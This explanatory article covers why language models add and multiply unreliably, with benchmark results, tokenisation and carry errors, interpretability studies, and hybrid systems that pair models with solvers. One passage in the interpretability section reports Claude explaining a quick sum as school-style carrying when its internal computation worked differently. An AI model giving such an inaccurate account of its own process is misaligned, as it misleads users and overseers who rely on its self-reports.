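# Why language models calculate unreliably but rank and describe well, and how to build hybrid systems on that difference

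## What calculating, ranking and solving mean here

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that takes in text and produces more text. People use these models to write, translate, program and produce numbers: a sum, a cost forecast, a mark out of ten for a job application. These numbers vary in quality. A model can describe a town's finances sensibly but get the total wrong, or give job applications marks that mean little on their own but still rank them in a reasonable order. Some engineers therefore use the model for reading and judging and a conventional program for computing.

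### How a model writes a number

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, a model given "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and smaller probabilities to other words. To generate text, a program picks one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a special end marker. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a less probable word, which is why the same question can get different answers.

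Strictly, the units are tokens, and a token can be a whole word, a piece of one, a punctuation mark or a single character. By the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens make about 75 words of English. A long number usually takes up several tokens. How a model splits numbers is one source of its errors, and model families split them differently. Qwen models use one token per digit, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), whereas newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *Modular Arithmetic* with the sum 347 + 231. A model with single-digit tokens writes 5, then 7, then 8, running the network afresh for each, while a model with three-digit tokens has to produce 578 in a single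 run.

A pocket calculator follows a fixed procedure. Its circuits work in binary, but the long addition taught in school shows the idea. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to line up the two numbers, add the digits column by column from the right, and carry a one whenever a column comes to more than nine. In 4,728 + 5,274, the last column gives 8 + 4 = 12, so the 2 stays and the 1 moves left. That carry brings the next column to 10, and the same happens in the two columns after it, so the total is 10,002. If the second number were 5,271 instead, no column would carry and the total would be 9,999.

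A model writes the same total from left to right. The first digit should be 1 in one case and 9 in the other, because the two cases differ in the column the model writes last. So the network has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes any of the answer. It may do this well and put nearly all its probability on the right digit. But no step in the loop checks that digit, and once the program has added it to the text, the model predicts the remaining digits from it, even if it is wrong.

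### Three ways of getting a number from a model

One way is for the model to give the result of a sum immediately, before generating any other text. Bie and colleagues asked for this by adding "Write just the answer" to each sum in their test.

In written-out reasoning, or chain of thought, the model generates intermediate steps before the result, and each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next token. For the addition above, a model can write out the columns from right to left, including carries, and then copy the digits into the usual order. Developers used to get models to write such steps by putting worked examples in the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin explain that current models produce them by default because developers train them to. The steps are still predicted text, so any of them can be wrong.

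Users often cannot see this reasoning. The models in OpenAI's developer guide may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens before the visible answer, and OpenAI keeps those tokens hidden. Developers can adjust the amount of reasoning through an effort setting. Some models accept "none", but GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI recommends for most reasoning work, does not. A model may therefore generate pages of reasoning before it shows a single number, even when the user asked for just the answer.

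The remaining way is to have the model call code. The model writes a short program, a separate interpreter runs it, and the result comes back as text. The model predicts the call as it predicts any other output, because developers add actions such as "use the calculator" to the things it can generate. A sample request in OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* is to multiply 4 by 3.82, then take the square root twice. Python, not the language model, does the arithmetic, getting 15.28 for the product and about 1.977 for the final answer.

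The model still has to call the tool, write the right expression and copy the result correctly. Writing the right expression can be harder than it sounds. In Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the sample request is for the mean and standard deviation of the whole numbers from 1 to 10. The mean is 5.5, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 2.87 if those ten numbers are the full set and 3.03 if they are a sample from a larger one. Python can compute either accurately, but which one the user wants depends on what the numbers are for.

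In most disputes about whether language models can do arithmetic, people confuse these three ways of getting a number. One person posts a wrong product from a quick reply, another gets the right product from the same model with Python switched on, and each thinks the other is mistaken. Both can be reporting accurately, because the first result shows what the network can do in a few runs, while the second comes from a system that includes a calculator. A claim about a model's arithmetic therefore means little without an account of how the model got the number. Bie and colleagues helpfully list Gemini 2.5 Pro and "Gemini 2.5 Pro with Code Execution" as separate entries among the models they tested.

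### Scores, comparisons and rankings

An exact calculation is wrong if any digit is wrong, so a payroll total that is off by a hundred dollars is wrong. An estimate only has to be close. If a bridge repair ends up costing $52,000, then $50,000 was a good estimate.

A pointwise score is a number that a model gives to one item considered alone, such as 7 out of 10 for the urgency of a leaking roof. The score has no unit, and it is hard to say what would make 7 correct and 6 incorrect. A pairwise comparison requires less, because the model only judges which of two items has more of some quality, for example whether the roof is more urgent than a faulty drain. Jurafsky and Martin describe both methods as ways for a person or another model to grade the output of language models. Both also work for items such as repairs and job applications.

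A ranking puts a whole set of items in order. A model can write the ordered list directly, or a program can sort the items by their pointwise scores. A program can also build the ranking from pairwise comparisons, which takes more work because twelve items make 66 pairs. The judgements may also contradict each other, with the roof above the drain, the drain above the bridge and the bridge above the roof. Statistical methods such as the Bradley–Terry model can turn even contradictory comparisons into one score per item.

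Scores also carry more information than rankings. Suppose three runners finish a race in 41:10, 41:12 and 47:30. Their places (first, second and third) are ordinal information, which gives only the order. Their times are cardinal information, which also gives the size of the differences. The winner finished two seconds ahead of the second runner and more than six minutes ahead of the third, but the places would have been the same if the third runner had finished in 41:13.

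A model's scores may give only an order, even when they look like measurements. Scores of 9, 8 and 4 suggest a small gap and then a large one, as finishing times in a race would, but they may contain no more information than first, second and third place. A correct order doesn't show that the gaps mean anything, so the gaps need a separate check.

The usual check on the order is a rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings of the same items agree. It runs from 1 for identical orderings to -1 for exactly opposite ones, and values near 0 mean that the orderings have little to do with each other. The common version is Spearman's. For each item, take the difference *d* between its positions in the two orderings and square it. If there are *n* items and no ties, the correlation is

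1 − 6 × (sum of the *d*² values) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Say an engineer ranks five repairs, and a model produces the same ranking except that it swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth. Four repairs have moved by one place each, so the squared differences in rank sum to 4, and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

The formula uses only positions, so it doesn't measure how far off the numbers are. If three repairs cost $10,000, $40,000 and $200,000, and a model estimates $30,000, $35,000 and $50,000, the estimates are bad but the rank correlation is a perfect 1. A high rank correlation is therefore useful to anyone who needs only the order, but it doesn't justify adding up the estimates.

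### Solvers and hybrid systems

A solver is a conventional program that computes an answer by a fixed procedure. The term covers optimisers, which search for the best choice under a set of rules, as well as statistical estimators and code interpreters. Solvers are precise, but they need the problem stated in a formal language, which most people cannot write. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, a tutorial on combining solvers with language models, Szeider (2026) quotes a promise that the computer scientist Eugene Freuder made for the field in 1997: "The user states the problem, the computer solves it." Szeider thinks people get stuck at stating the problem. For example, few people who can describe a fair timetable in words could also write the constraints that define "fair".

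A language model can help with that half. In one of Szeider's examples, a user asks for the shortest tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals, starting in Vienna, and supplies a table of distances. The model writes the request in a language for stating constraints: visit every city once, put Vienna first, and minimize the total distance. The solver then finds a route of 1,564 km and proves that none of the 40,320 possible orders for the other eight cities gives a shorter one.

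In a hybrid system, a language model supplies semantic signals and a solver does the calculation. A semantic signal is anything the model derives from meaning and passes to another program, such as a label, a description, a comparison, a constraint or an estimate of a likely value. A chatbot that calls Python is a small hybrid system by this definition.

Suppose a town has $100,000 and must choose which of four repairs to fund. This example shows how calculating, ranking and solving work together. The table gives each repair's cost and two possible sets of importance scores.

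| Repair | Cost | Importance, version A | Importance, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School roof | $60,000 | 9 | 20 |
| Footbridge | $50,000 | 8 | 8 |
| Storm drain | $45,000 | 7 | 7 |
| Library heating | $35,000 | 4 | 4 |

The town can afford two repairs at most. If it chose them in order of importance, it would fund the roof, find that neither the bridge nor the drain fits in the remaining $40,000, and fund the heating instead. Under version A that is the wrong choice, because the roof and the heating score 13 together, while the bridge and the drain score 15 for the same $95,000. Under version B the roof and the heating are the better choice, with 24 against 15. The four repairs rank in the same order in both versions, so the ranking alone is not enough here to find the best plan, which depends on how much more the roof matters.

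Checking combinations of repairs against the budget is computation. A clerk could do it on paper for four repairs, but twenty repairs allow more than a million combinations and need a solver. Deciding how much each repair matters takes judgement, because somebody has to read the inspection reports and residents' letters and weigh a damp classroom against a flooded street. Part of that judgement is political and belongs to the council. Once the council has set its criteria, a model can read the documents and apply those criteria to each case.

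The model can contribute to such a system by comparing the repairs two at a time, and a statistical program then turns its judgements into scores. It can also write the formulation, which is the set of variables, objective and constraints given to the solver. If a memo from the roads department mentions that the drain runs under a street due for resurfacing, the formulation needs a rule that the drain be repaired before the street is resurfaced. That rule cannot be derived from a list of costs.

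A language model can also supply a prior or other guidance. A prior is a probability distribution that represents what someone believes before seeing the data. Drawing on training text about old footbridges, a model might put the cost of this one between $40,000 and $80,000, most likely near $50,000. A statistical estimator can combine that prior with the contractors' quotes, giving the prior less weight as quotes accumulate. Other guidance can direct a solver's search, for instance by suggesting which combinations of repairs to try first when there are too many to try them all.

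## How often current models calculate wrongly

Whether a model needs a solver depends partly on how often it calculates wrongly by itself. In tests from 2026, three of the strongest models, which could reason at length before answering, multiplied pairs of twenty-digit numbers without a mistake. A small model that had to answer at once got 97% of its three-digit products wrong.

### Adding long numbers

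In February 2026, Bie and colleagues at Google published a large test of addition. They drew 100 random pairs of numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits, giving each model 10,000 sums. They marked leniently, ignoring commas and accepting any response that contained the right number, even if a wrong number followed.

The models all date from 2025 or earlier and include Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without code, none of them added long numbers reliably. Most already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits, and accuracy fell further as the numbers got longer, though not steadily. For example, GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold up to three digits. The paper doesn't give the models' reasoning settings, so some of them may have used hidden reasoning.

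Most of the wrong totals come from misalignment or from a bad carry. In a misalignment error, the model adds as if one of the numbers were shifted sideways. The sum 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. In what Bie and colleagues call a close carry error, the model carries a one when a column adds up to exactly 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to exactly 10, as when it gives 20 for 11 + 19.

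Misaligned numbers and wrong carries account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Claude mostly got carries wrong, while the other two mostly misaligned the numbers. A wrong carry is hard to spot by eye because it usually leaves most of the digits intact, whereas misalignment corrupts the whole total. Some models also gave answers that were far too long, a few of them running to thousands of digits.

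Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short Python script for the calculation. It still made some errors, sometimes because it didn't use the tool and sometimes because it miscopied the result. A system that gives a model a calculator therefore needs to check that the number in the reply matches the calculator's output.

Newer models do much better. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports a test of several of them on October 31, 2026, with 20 sums at each of five lengths and 20 products at each of six, 220 problems in all. The models ran at a high reasoning setting with up to 32,768 tokens per problem, and the paper mentions no tools. The test compared them with Mohsenvand's own system for exact arithmetic, also called Sketchpad, but Mohsenvand fixed the problems and the marking rule in advance. The table gives the number of correct answers out of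 20 on some of the longer problems.

| Model | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 10 × 10 digits | Products, 20 × 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 0 | 19 | 5 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 20 | 7 |
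| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 3 |

The top three models made no mistakes on sums of up to 100 digits, where the 2025 models had struggled. They were newer and certainly had room to reason, so the comparison can't show which of the two made the difference. Each of the three got all 60 sums of 10, 30 or 100 digits right, but that doesn't prove they never make mistakes, because a model that gets one sum in a hundred wrong would still have a better than even chance of the same result.

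The remaining errors are hard to notice. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 made seven between them, all on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Each time, the model finished well within its token budget and gave a complete answer in the same form as its correct ones. The wrong totals differed from the right ones in 1 to 637 digits. By contrast, most of the open models' failures came from running out of tokens, which a user would notice.

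More reasoning doesn't always help, either. The smallest model in the test, Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 23 of the 220 problems right without reasoning and only 3 with it, because it ran out of tokens while reasoning on all the others. Yet Sketchpad, a system built around the same model, got all 220 right. Mohsenvand trained the model to do one step at a time, such as adding two digits and a carry, while an ordinary program laid out the sum and moved the model from column to column.

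### Multiplying

Few people need to add thousand-digit numbers, but multiplication becomes hard at more ordinary lengths because it requires multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other.

*LLM Mental Math*, by the GitHub user sanand0 (2025), tests models on seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. In an update of June 15, 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, but Amazon Nova 2 Lite, also a recent model, got only 10. No model solved the nine-digit problem in the first round, in May 2025.

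This is a very small test, which sanand0 calls an informal check. A model that got the nine-digit product wrong one time in five would have about a one-in-three chance of getting it right on all five tries. It's unclear from the page whether the models could reason or use tools. The comparison with 2025 is also flawed. The correct product has 18 digits, more than ordinary JavaScript numbers can hold exactly, so the script that marked the first round checked answers against a rounded number and may have marked right ones wrong.

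Results on Mohsenvand's longer and larger set of multiplication problems support the main finding. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each got all 120 right, including 20 products of two twenty-digit numbers. Multiplication at the lengths people use is close to solved for late-2026 models with plenty of room to reason.

*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, April 2026) reports a test of 10,000 multiplications, each presented as text, as an image and, where a model could take it, as audio. It compares problems by their arithmetic load, which is the total number of digits in the two numbers times the number of nonzero digits. The load of 47 × 36 is 4 × 4 = 16, and two four-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 8 × 8 = 64.

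Accuracy drops sharply as the numbers get longer. A curve that Balter and colleagues fitted to GPT-5.4's answers puts the chance of a correct product at 99.5% for two three-digit numbers, 68% for two four-digit numbers and below 1% for two five-digit numbers, all without zeros. The same calculation gives 18% at four digits for GPT-4o, from 2024. In a separate check, the models were over 99% correct at reading the numbers in every format, so the errors come from the multiplication.

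Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, making no mistakes up to a load of 100. When Balter and colleagues extended the test for this model, it began to make mistakes only near a load of 360, which involved multiplying ten-digit numbers, such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It also produced at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took over an hour per format, while they took minutes.

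The token counts suggest that GPT-5.4 answered with little or no reasoning, and sanand0's results support this. In those tests GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller model of the same generation, got 30 of 35 tries right. Only 15 of the 35 involved numbers of four digits or fewer, so it must have solved at least 15 of the 20 longer ones, where the fitted curve puts GPT-5.4's chance of a correct answer at 12% or less. That gap is hard to explain without a difference in settings.

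### Answering without written steps

Two groups have measured what models can do when they can't write anything before the answer. In October 2026, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications, up to a three-digit number times a four-digit one. Each model could generate at most ten tokens, enough for the product and nothing else. Overall accuracy ranged from 25% for Llama 3.2 3B to 61% for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Almost half of the problems multiplied two two-digit numbers, which raised the overall scores. When both numbers had three digits, Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% right and Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 2.6%.

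The wrong answers from Qwen3.5-2B were off by only 1.1% on average. For 312 × 487, which is 151,944, an error of that size would be about 1,700. So the model often estimated the answer well but failed to calculate it exactly.

Larger models can do more without writing out their reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of tasks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other fields, all under this restriction. They compared each model's success rate with the time people need for the same tasks. GPT-5.5 solves about half of the tasks that take a person roughly three minutes. The task length that models can handle at this success rate has doubled about once a year since 2019.

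Three minutes is a rough figure, and it isn't specific to arithmetic. Some tasks test recall of facts, and the people who were timed had a calculator, paper and pencil. For some sets of tasks, a language model estimated the human times. The yearly doubling is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. The result still shows that a model without written steps can do more than recall things. But the measure is defined by a 50% success rate, which is too low for anyone who needs exact numbers from quick replies.

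### Everyday calculations

Outside arithmetic tests, when people need a model to calculate, they usually ask a practical question, such as what a deposit will be worth or what resistor they need. The model has to pick a formula, fill in the values, calculate and round. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda et al., 2025) tested five chatbots on 500 such questions in October 2025, using the same web interfaces as ordinary users. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63% right, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%. The paper doesn't report whether the chatbots reasoned or ran code.

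Herambourg and colleagues attributed 34.7% of the errors to rounding or precision and 33.4% to calculation. Wrong formulas caused 13.4% and wrong assumptions 11.8%. On these figures, about two thirds of the errors are mechanical, and a calculator should prevent most of them. The researchers conclude that models can plan a calculation but can't carry it out reliably.

Most of the authors work for Omni Calculator, a company whose online calculators supplied the correct answers. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but the marking was strict, since an answer counted as correct only if it matched the calculator's displayed result exactly after rounding.

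In one question, $50,000 grows for 18 months at 5% a year, compounded weekly. The correct final amount is $53,892.27. ChatGPT-5 gave $53,908.65, which is 0.03% too high, and DeepSeek gave $53,890.45, which is 0.003% too low. Both answers count as wrong, though either would do as an estimate.

Other errors are serious by any standard. When asked for the chance of matching five balls in a lottery that draws six from 76, ChatGPT-5 gave 1 in 401,397 instead of 1 in 520,521. In its working, it put the number of possible draws at about 2.27 billion, roughly ten times too high.

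The labels on the errors are not always reliable, though. In one retirement question, a 35-year-old has $40,000, saves $500 a month until age 67 and expects a 7% annual return, compounded annually. The calculator's answer is $1,009,919.76. Grok 4 gave $1,056,211.38, and Herambourg and colleagues attribute the difference to an error of about $48 in the growth of the original $40,000, which can't account for a gap of more than $46,000. Both totals are correct to the cent, the calculator's if each year's $6,000 goes in at the end of the year and Grok's if it goes in at the start. The question doesn't specify the timing, so a calculator couldn't have settled which total was right, although end-of-year deposits fit monthly saving rather better.

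The scores by subject also suggest that arithmetic accounts for only some of the errors. Every chatbot did much better on mathematics and unit conversions (60% to 83%) than on physics (27% to 44%). DeepSeek got 74% of the mathematics right but only 10.5% of the biology and chemistry. Multiplication is no harder in a chemistry question, so these large differences probably depend on whether the chatbot knows the formula and its assumptions.

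### Engineering calculations

*TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, April 2026) seems to contradict ORCA. It contains 420 problems from a graduate textbook on hypersonic flow, which require the kind of calculation that engineers do when they design heat shields. An answer counts as exact if it is within 1% of the reference. Unlike ORCA, *TPS-CalcBench* also tested two of the models with a calculator. The model wrote out its numerical expressions and a Python interpreter evaluated each one.

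The calculator raised GPT-5.2's share of exact answers from 52.4% to 57.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 33.3% to 38.1%. It removed about a tenth of GPT-5.2's inexact answers and 7% of Claude's. If two thirds of the errors had been mechanical, as in ORCA, the gains should have been several times larger. A one-page sheet of common formulas helped Claude slightly more than the calculator did (40.5% exact) and GPT-5.2 slightly less (54.8%).

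Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is choosing the right formula. When a judge model graded the written solutions, its most common error tag was "wrong formula", at about 18% of the total, and using the calculator did not change the scores for choosing formulas. In one problem, GPT-5.2 had to prove a result about hypersonic flow but used a theory that only holds at moderate supersonic speeds. Its algebra was correct and it reached the expected conclusion, so checking only the final answer would have missed the error.

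The calculator experiment probably used only 42 problems, because all six percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 42 (22, 24 and 23 for GPT-5.2, and 14, 16 and 17 for Claude). If so, each model solved two more problems with the calculator, and a single problem determines whether the calculator or the formula sheet ranks higher.

The grading of the main set provides better evidence. GPT-5.2 reasoned well but missed the right number by more than 10% in 6.3% of the graded problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 11.9%. A calculator can help most in these cases, but they are a minority of both models' failures.

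### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the marking. ORCA marks an answer wrong for a slip in the fifth digit and classes the mistake as a rounding or calculation error. *TPS-CalcBench* accepts answers within 1%, which allows nearly all such slips, so the remaining errors are mostly large and tend to come from using the wrong formula. The subjects differ as well. Models usually know the formula for compound interest, which is in many web pages and textbooks, so their errors there are usually in the calculation. They are less likely to know the correlations for hypersonic heating, which are in only a few specialist books.

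ORCA and *TPS-CalcBench* therefore measure largely different problems. ORCA shows how often a chatbot in late 2025 failed to give the exact figure that a calculator would have given, and *TPS-CalcBench* shows how little a calculator helps when the model has set up the wrong problem.

MedCalc-Bench, a medical benchmark, shows both kinds of error. A model reads a patient's notes and calculates one of 55 clinical scores, such as an estimate of kidney function. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) added the formula or scoring rules to the prompt and changed nothing else. The accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that errors in recalling the formula lower such models' accuracy by about 30 percentage points, arithmetic errors by 5 to 13, and errors in finding the right values in the notes by 3 to 5. The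 arithmetic figure may be too low, because the model had access to Python and may have used it without being told to.

The audit also found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own code. For example, a misspelling of "liver disease" meant that no patient with liver disease got the points for it. As with the rounded answer key in sanand0's first round, conventional software gave wrong numbers because a person set it up wrongly, which can also happen when a model writes the formulation for a solver.

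Results from the summer of 2026 suggest that tools still help strong models, though how much depends on the work. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (July 2026) tested models with access to SageMath, a program for advanced mathematics. With SageMath, the share of problems solved rose from 67.7% to 75.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 66.2% to 73.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Another model gained only 1.5 points, and more than half of its calls to the program failed.

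The best models barely need to run code to solve textbook science problems. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) tested models on 436 problems in atmospheric science. GPT-5.5, with reasoning and Python, came within 5% of the right answer on 97.6% of them. Without running code, models that could program scored at most about three points lower.

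Code made a clearer difference when a calculation had to be repeated until it converged. Finding the diameter of a particle in air, for instance, requires a correction factor that depends on the diameter, so one has to guess, correct and repeat until the value stops changing. Models that answered in prose often stopped after one round or only stated that the step needed repeating, whereas a program runs the loop to the end. Code didn't fix errors in the choice of method. Even strong models tended to use the standard method when the conditions in the problem ruled it out, sometimes after explicit instructions to do otherwise.

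Ran and colleagues also found that multiple-choice questions can hide wrong calculations. They had models answer 670 questions from an older benchmark twice, once by choosing from four options and once by computing the answer in code with the options hidden. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning, chose the right option 94.5% of the time but computed the right number, to within 5%, only 60% of the time. After removing questions with faulty answer keys and correcting for lucky guesses, they still found a gap of 12 to 27 percentage points across the models. In many cases, the model calculated the same wrong number both times and, when it could see the options, picked the nearest one.

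## Why exact calculation fails inside the model

Language models get sums wrong for several reasons, and the evidence for these is uneven. Researchers can record what each part of a small public model does during a sum, then change that part to see what happens. Outsiders studying GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1 mostly have to infer the causes from the wrong answers.

### Numbers in pieces

GPT-5's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, cuts a long number into groups of three digits from the left. If one or two digits are left over, they form a shorter token at the end. So 123456 becomes 123 and 456, while 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The first token is the same, but it stands for 123,000 in the first number and 1,230,000 in the second. To add two numbers, the network has to compute each token's place value from the number of digits that follow it.

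Bie and colleagues found several signs that this goes wrong. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token. The rate of misalignment errors in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 rose and fell in a three-digit cycle. Both models seem to use three-digit tokens. The evidence for Claude is that Anthropic's token counter adds one token for every three digits. Gemini and Gemma, which use one token per digit, showed no such cycle.

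The size of the shift also fits, because it matches the width of one token in each case. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned two numbers, they most often shifted one of them by three places, whereas the Gemini and Gemma models typically shifted it by one.

These patterns in the errors are weaker evidence than an experiment would be. Bie and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and Strouse (2024), in which GPT-4's accuracy improved when separators grouped the digits from the right, as the commas in 1,234,567 do.

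The models that use one token per digit misaligned numbers more often overall, so switching to single-digit tokens may not help. One possible reason is that a 60-digit number then takes up 60 tokens instead of 20, which leaves more positions to keep track of. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may reduce misalignment, and that mixing long and short ones cancels some of the benefit. The models also differ in size and training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the tokens.

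The tokens do not fully determine how a network calculates. *Modular Arithmetic* examined Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. (The B figures give the number of parameters, or adjustable weights, in billions.) It found separate pathways for each digit position, even in models that read 147 as a single token. All four models got at least 98.5% of the test sums right, so the network can recover the digits of a short number from its token.

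### Carries and the order of writing

The sum 555 + 444 is 999, and 555 + 445 is 1,000. The two problems differ by only one in the last column, but every digit of the total changes. A model that answers without writing out intermediate steps has to write the first digit of the total before it reaches that column.

Cases as extreme as this are rare. A carry can pass through a column only if the two digits there add up to exactly 9, which is true of one random pair in ten. Nine times out of ten, the next column is therefore enough to show whether a carry will reach the first digit, and the next two columns are enough 99 times out of 100. A network that uses only those columns will usually be right, so learning to use more would improve its training results only slightly. Bie and colleagues cite Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), who studied smaller models and attribute carry errors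 to this failure to anticipate a chain of carries.

Most of the carry errors that Bie and colleagues saw in larger models are at close carries, the columns that come to exactly 9 or 10. About a fifth of all columns in random sums are like this. They propose a simple model of the errors. Suppose that a language model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, and makes no other mistakes. The chance of a correct total with *n* close carries is then

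(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a model handles 98% of close carries correctly (*p* = 0.02), it gets a sum with 15 close carries right about 74% of the time (0.98¹⁵). To get 99% of such sums right, it would have to make no more than about one mistake in 1,500 close carries.

The 2% figure is only an illustration. To test the formula, Bie and colleagues picked sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits. They chose *p* for each model to match its overall error rate, so the test is where the first error occurs. If errors are independent, a model gets exactly *i* close carries right before its first mistake with probability *p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ. The observed positions often followed this pattern closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted on the last close carry, so their errors are not entirely independent of position.

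### What happens inside the network

The formula describes the errors but doesn't explain why a network would be unreliable at a carry. To find out why, researchers use interpretability, the study of how a network computes. One of their main methods is activation patching, in which they run the model on one sum and replace part of its internal activity with activity recorded during another. If the answer changes, the part they replaced helped produce the original answer.

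Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* on Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The problems were short, such as 226 − 68, with single-token answers. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce most of the correct answers. A neuron here is a unit whose value is high for some inputs and low for others.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, while others respond to whether a number is even or falls within a certain range. Many add a little to the scores of the answers that fit their pattern. For 226 − 68, enough of these additions go to 158 to give it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb. When they switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy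 on the problems it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points.

They also found that when the model fails, these neurons together give slightly less support to the correct answer than when it succeeds. A shortage of rules doesn't explain the failures, because the problems the model got wrong matched more of these neurons, on average, than the ones it got right.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a method that looks more like an algorithm. The study tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These models represent a number partly by its size, along a line, and partly by its position on several circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, like the hands of a clock. On the circle that repeats every 10, for instance, 7, 17 and 27 share a position, so this circle gives the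 last digit. To add two numbers, the model in effect starts with the hands at the first number and turns them by the amount of the second.

Activation patching supports this account. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the network's activity for a number with a reconstruction from the line and circles, the network did nearly as well. However, they couldn't isolate the step that performs the rotation around the circles, and the account fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models.

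*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows that one layer of Llama 3.1 8B uses such a mechanism both to add numbers and to work out dates. To find the month six months after August, the network converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. Goodfire suggests that a network would need several circles because positions on a large circle are imprecise. On the circle of 100, 17 sits right between 16 and 18, and the circle of 2 helps to separate them because only 17 is odd. The researchers could control the answers by changing the positions on the circles, but only by making the signal many times stronger than normal, and they call their account incomplete.

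The rules of thumb and the circles are probably two descriptions of much the same thing. For example, a neuron that responds to even numbers is a heuristic in one account and a reading of the circle of 2 in the other. Nikankin and colleagues consider such wave-like patterns only a part of the mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark treat them as its core. In both accounts, the network produces an exact number by combining several signals, some of them rough, so it can produce a wrong number if one signal is a little too weak.

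Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When it adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the total and another computes the last digit. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the total must be 95. But if the estimate is too far off, the same last digit leads to 85 or 105.

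When asked how it got 95, Claude describes carrying the one, the method taught in school. A model's explanation of a quick answer is therefore poor evidence of how it got the number. Anthropic adds that its method of tracing the model's computation captures only a fraction of it, even for short prompts.

### A noisy carry

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on why carries fail. The study tested Qwen3-4B, a small model with one-digit tokens, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The network seems to treat the carry as a smoothly varying quantity, although a carry is always a whole number.

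Finding the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136 requires the carry from the two columns to its right. Those columns add up to 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, or 1.51 hundreds, so the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the network estimates the 1.51 with random error and then rounds down. An error with a standard deviation of about 0.05 fits their data best.

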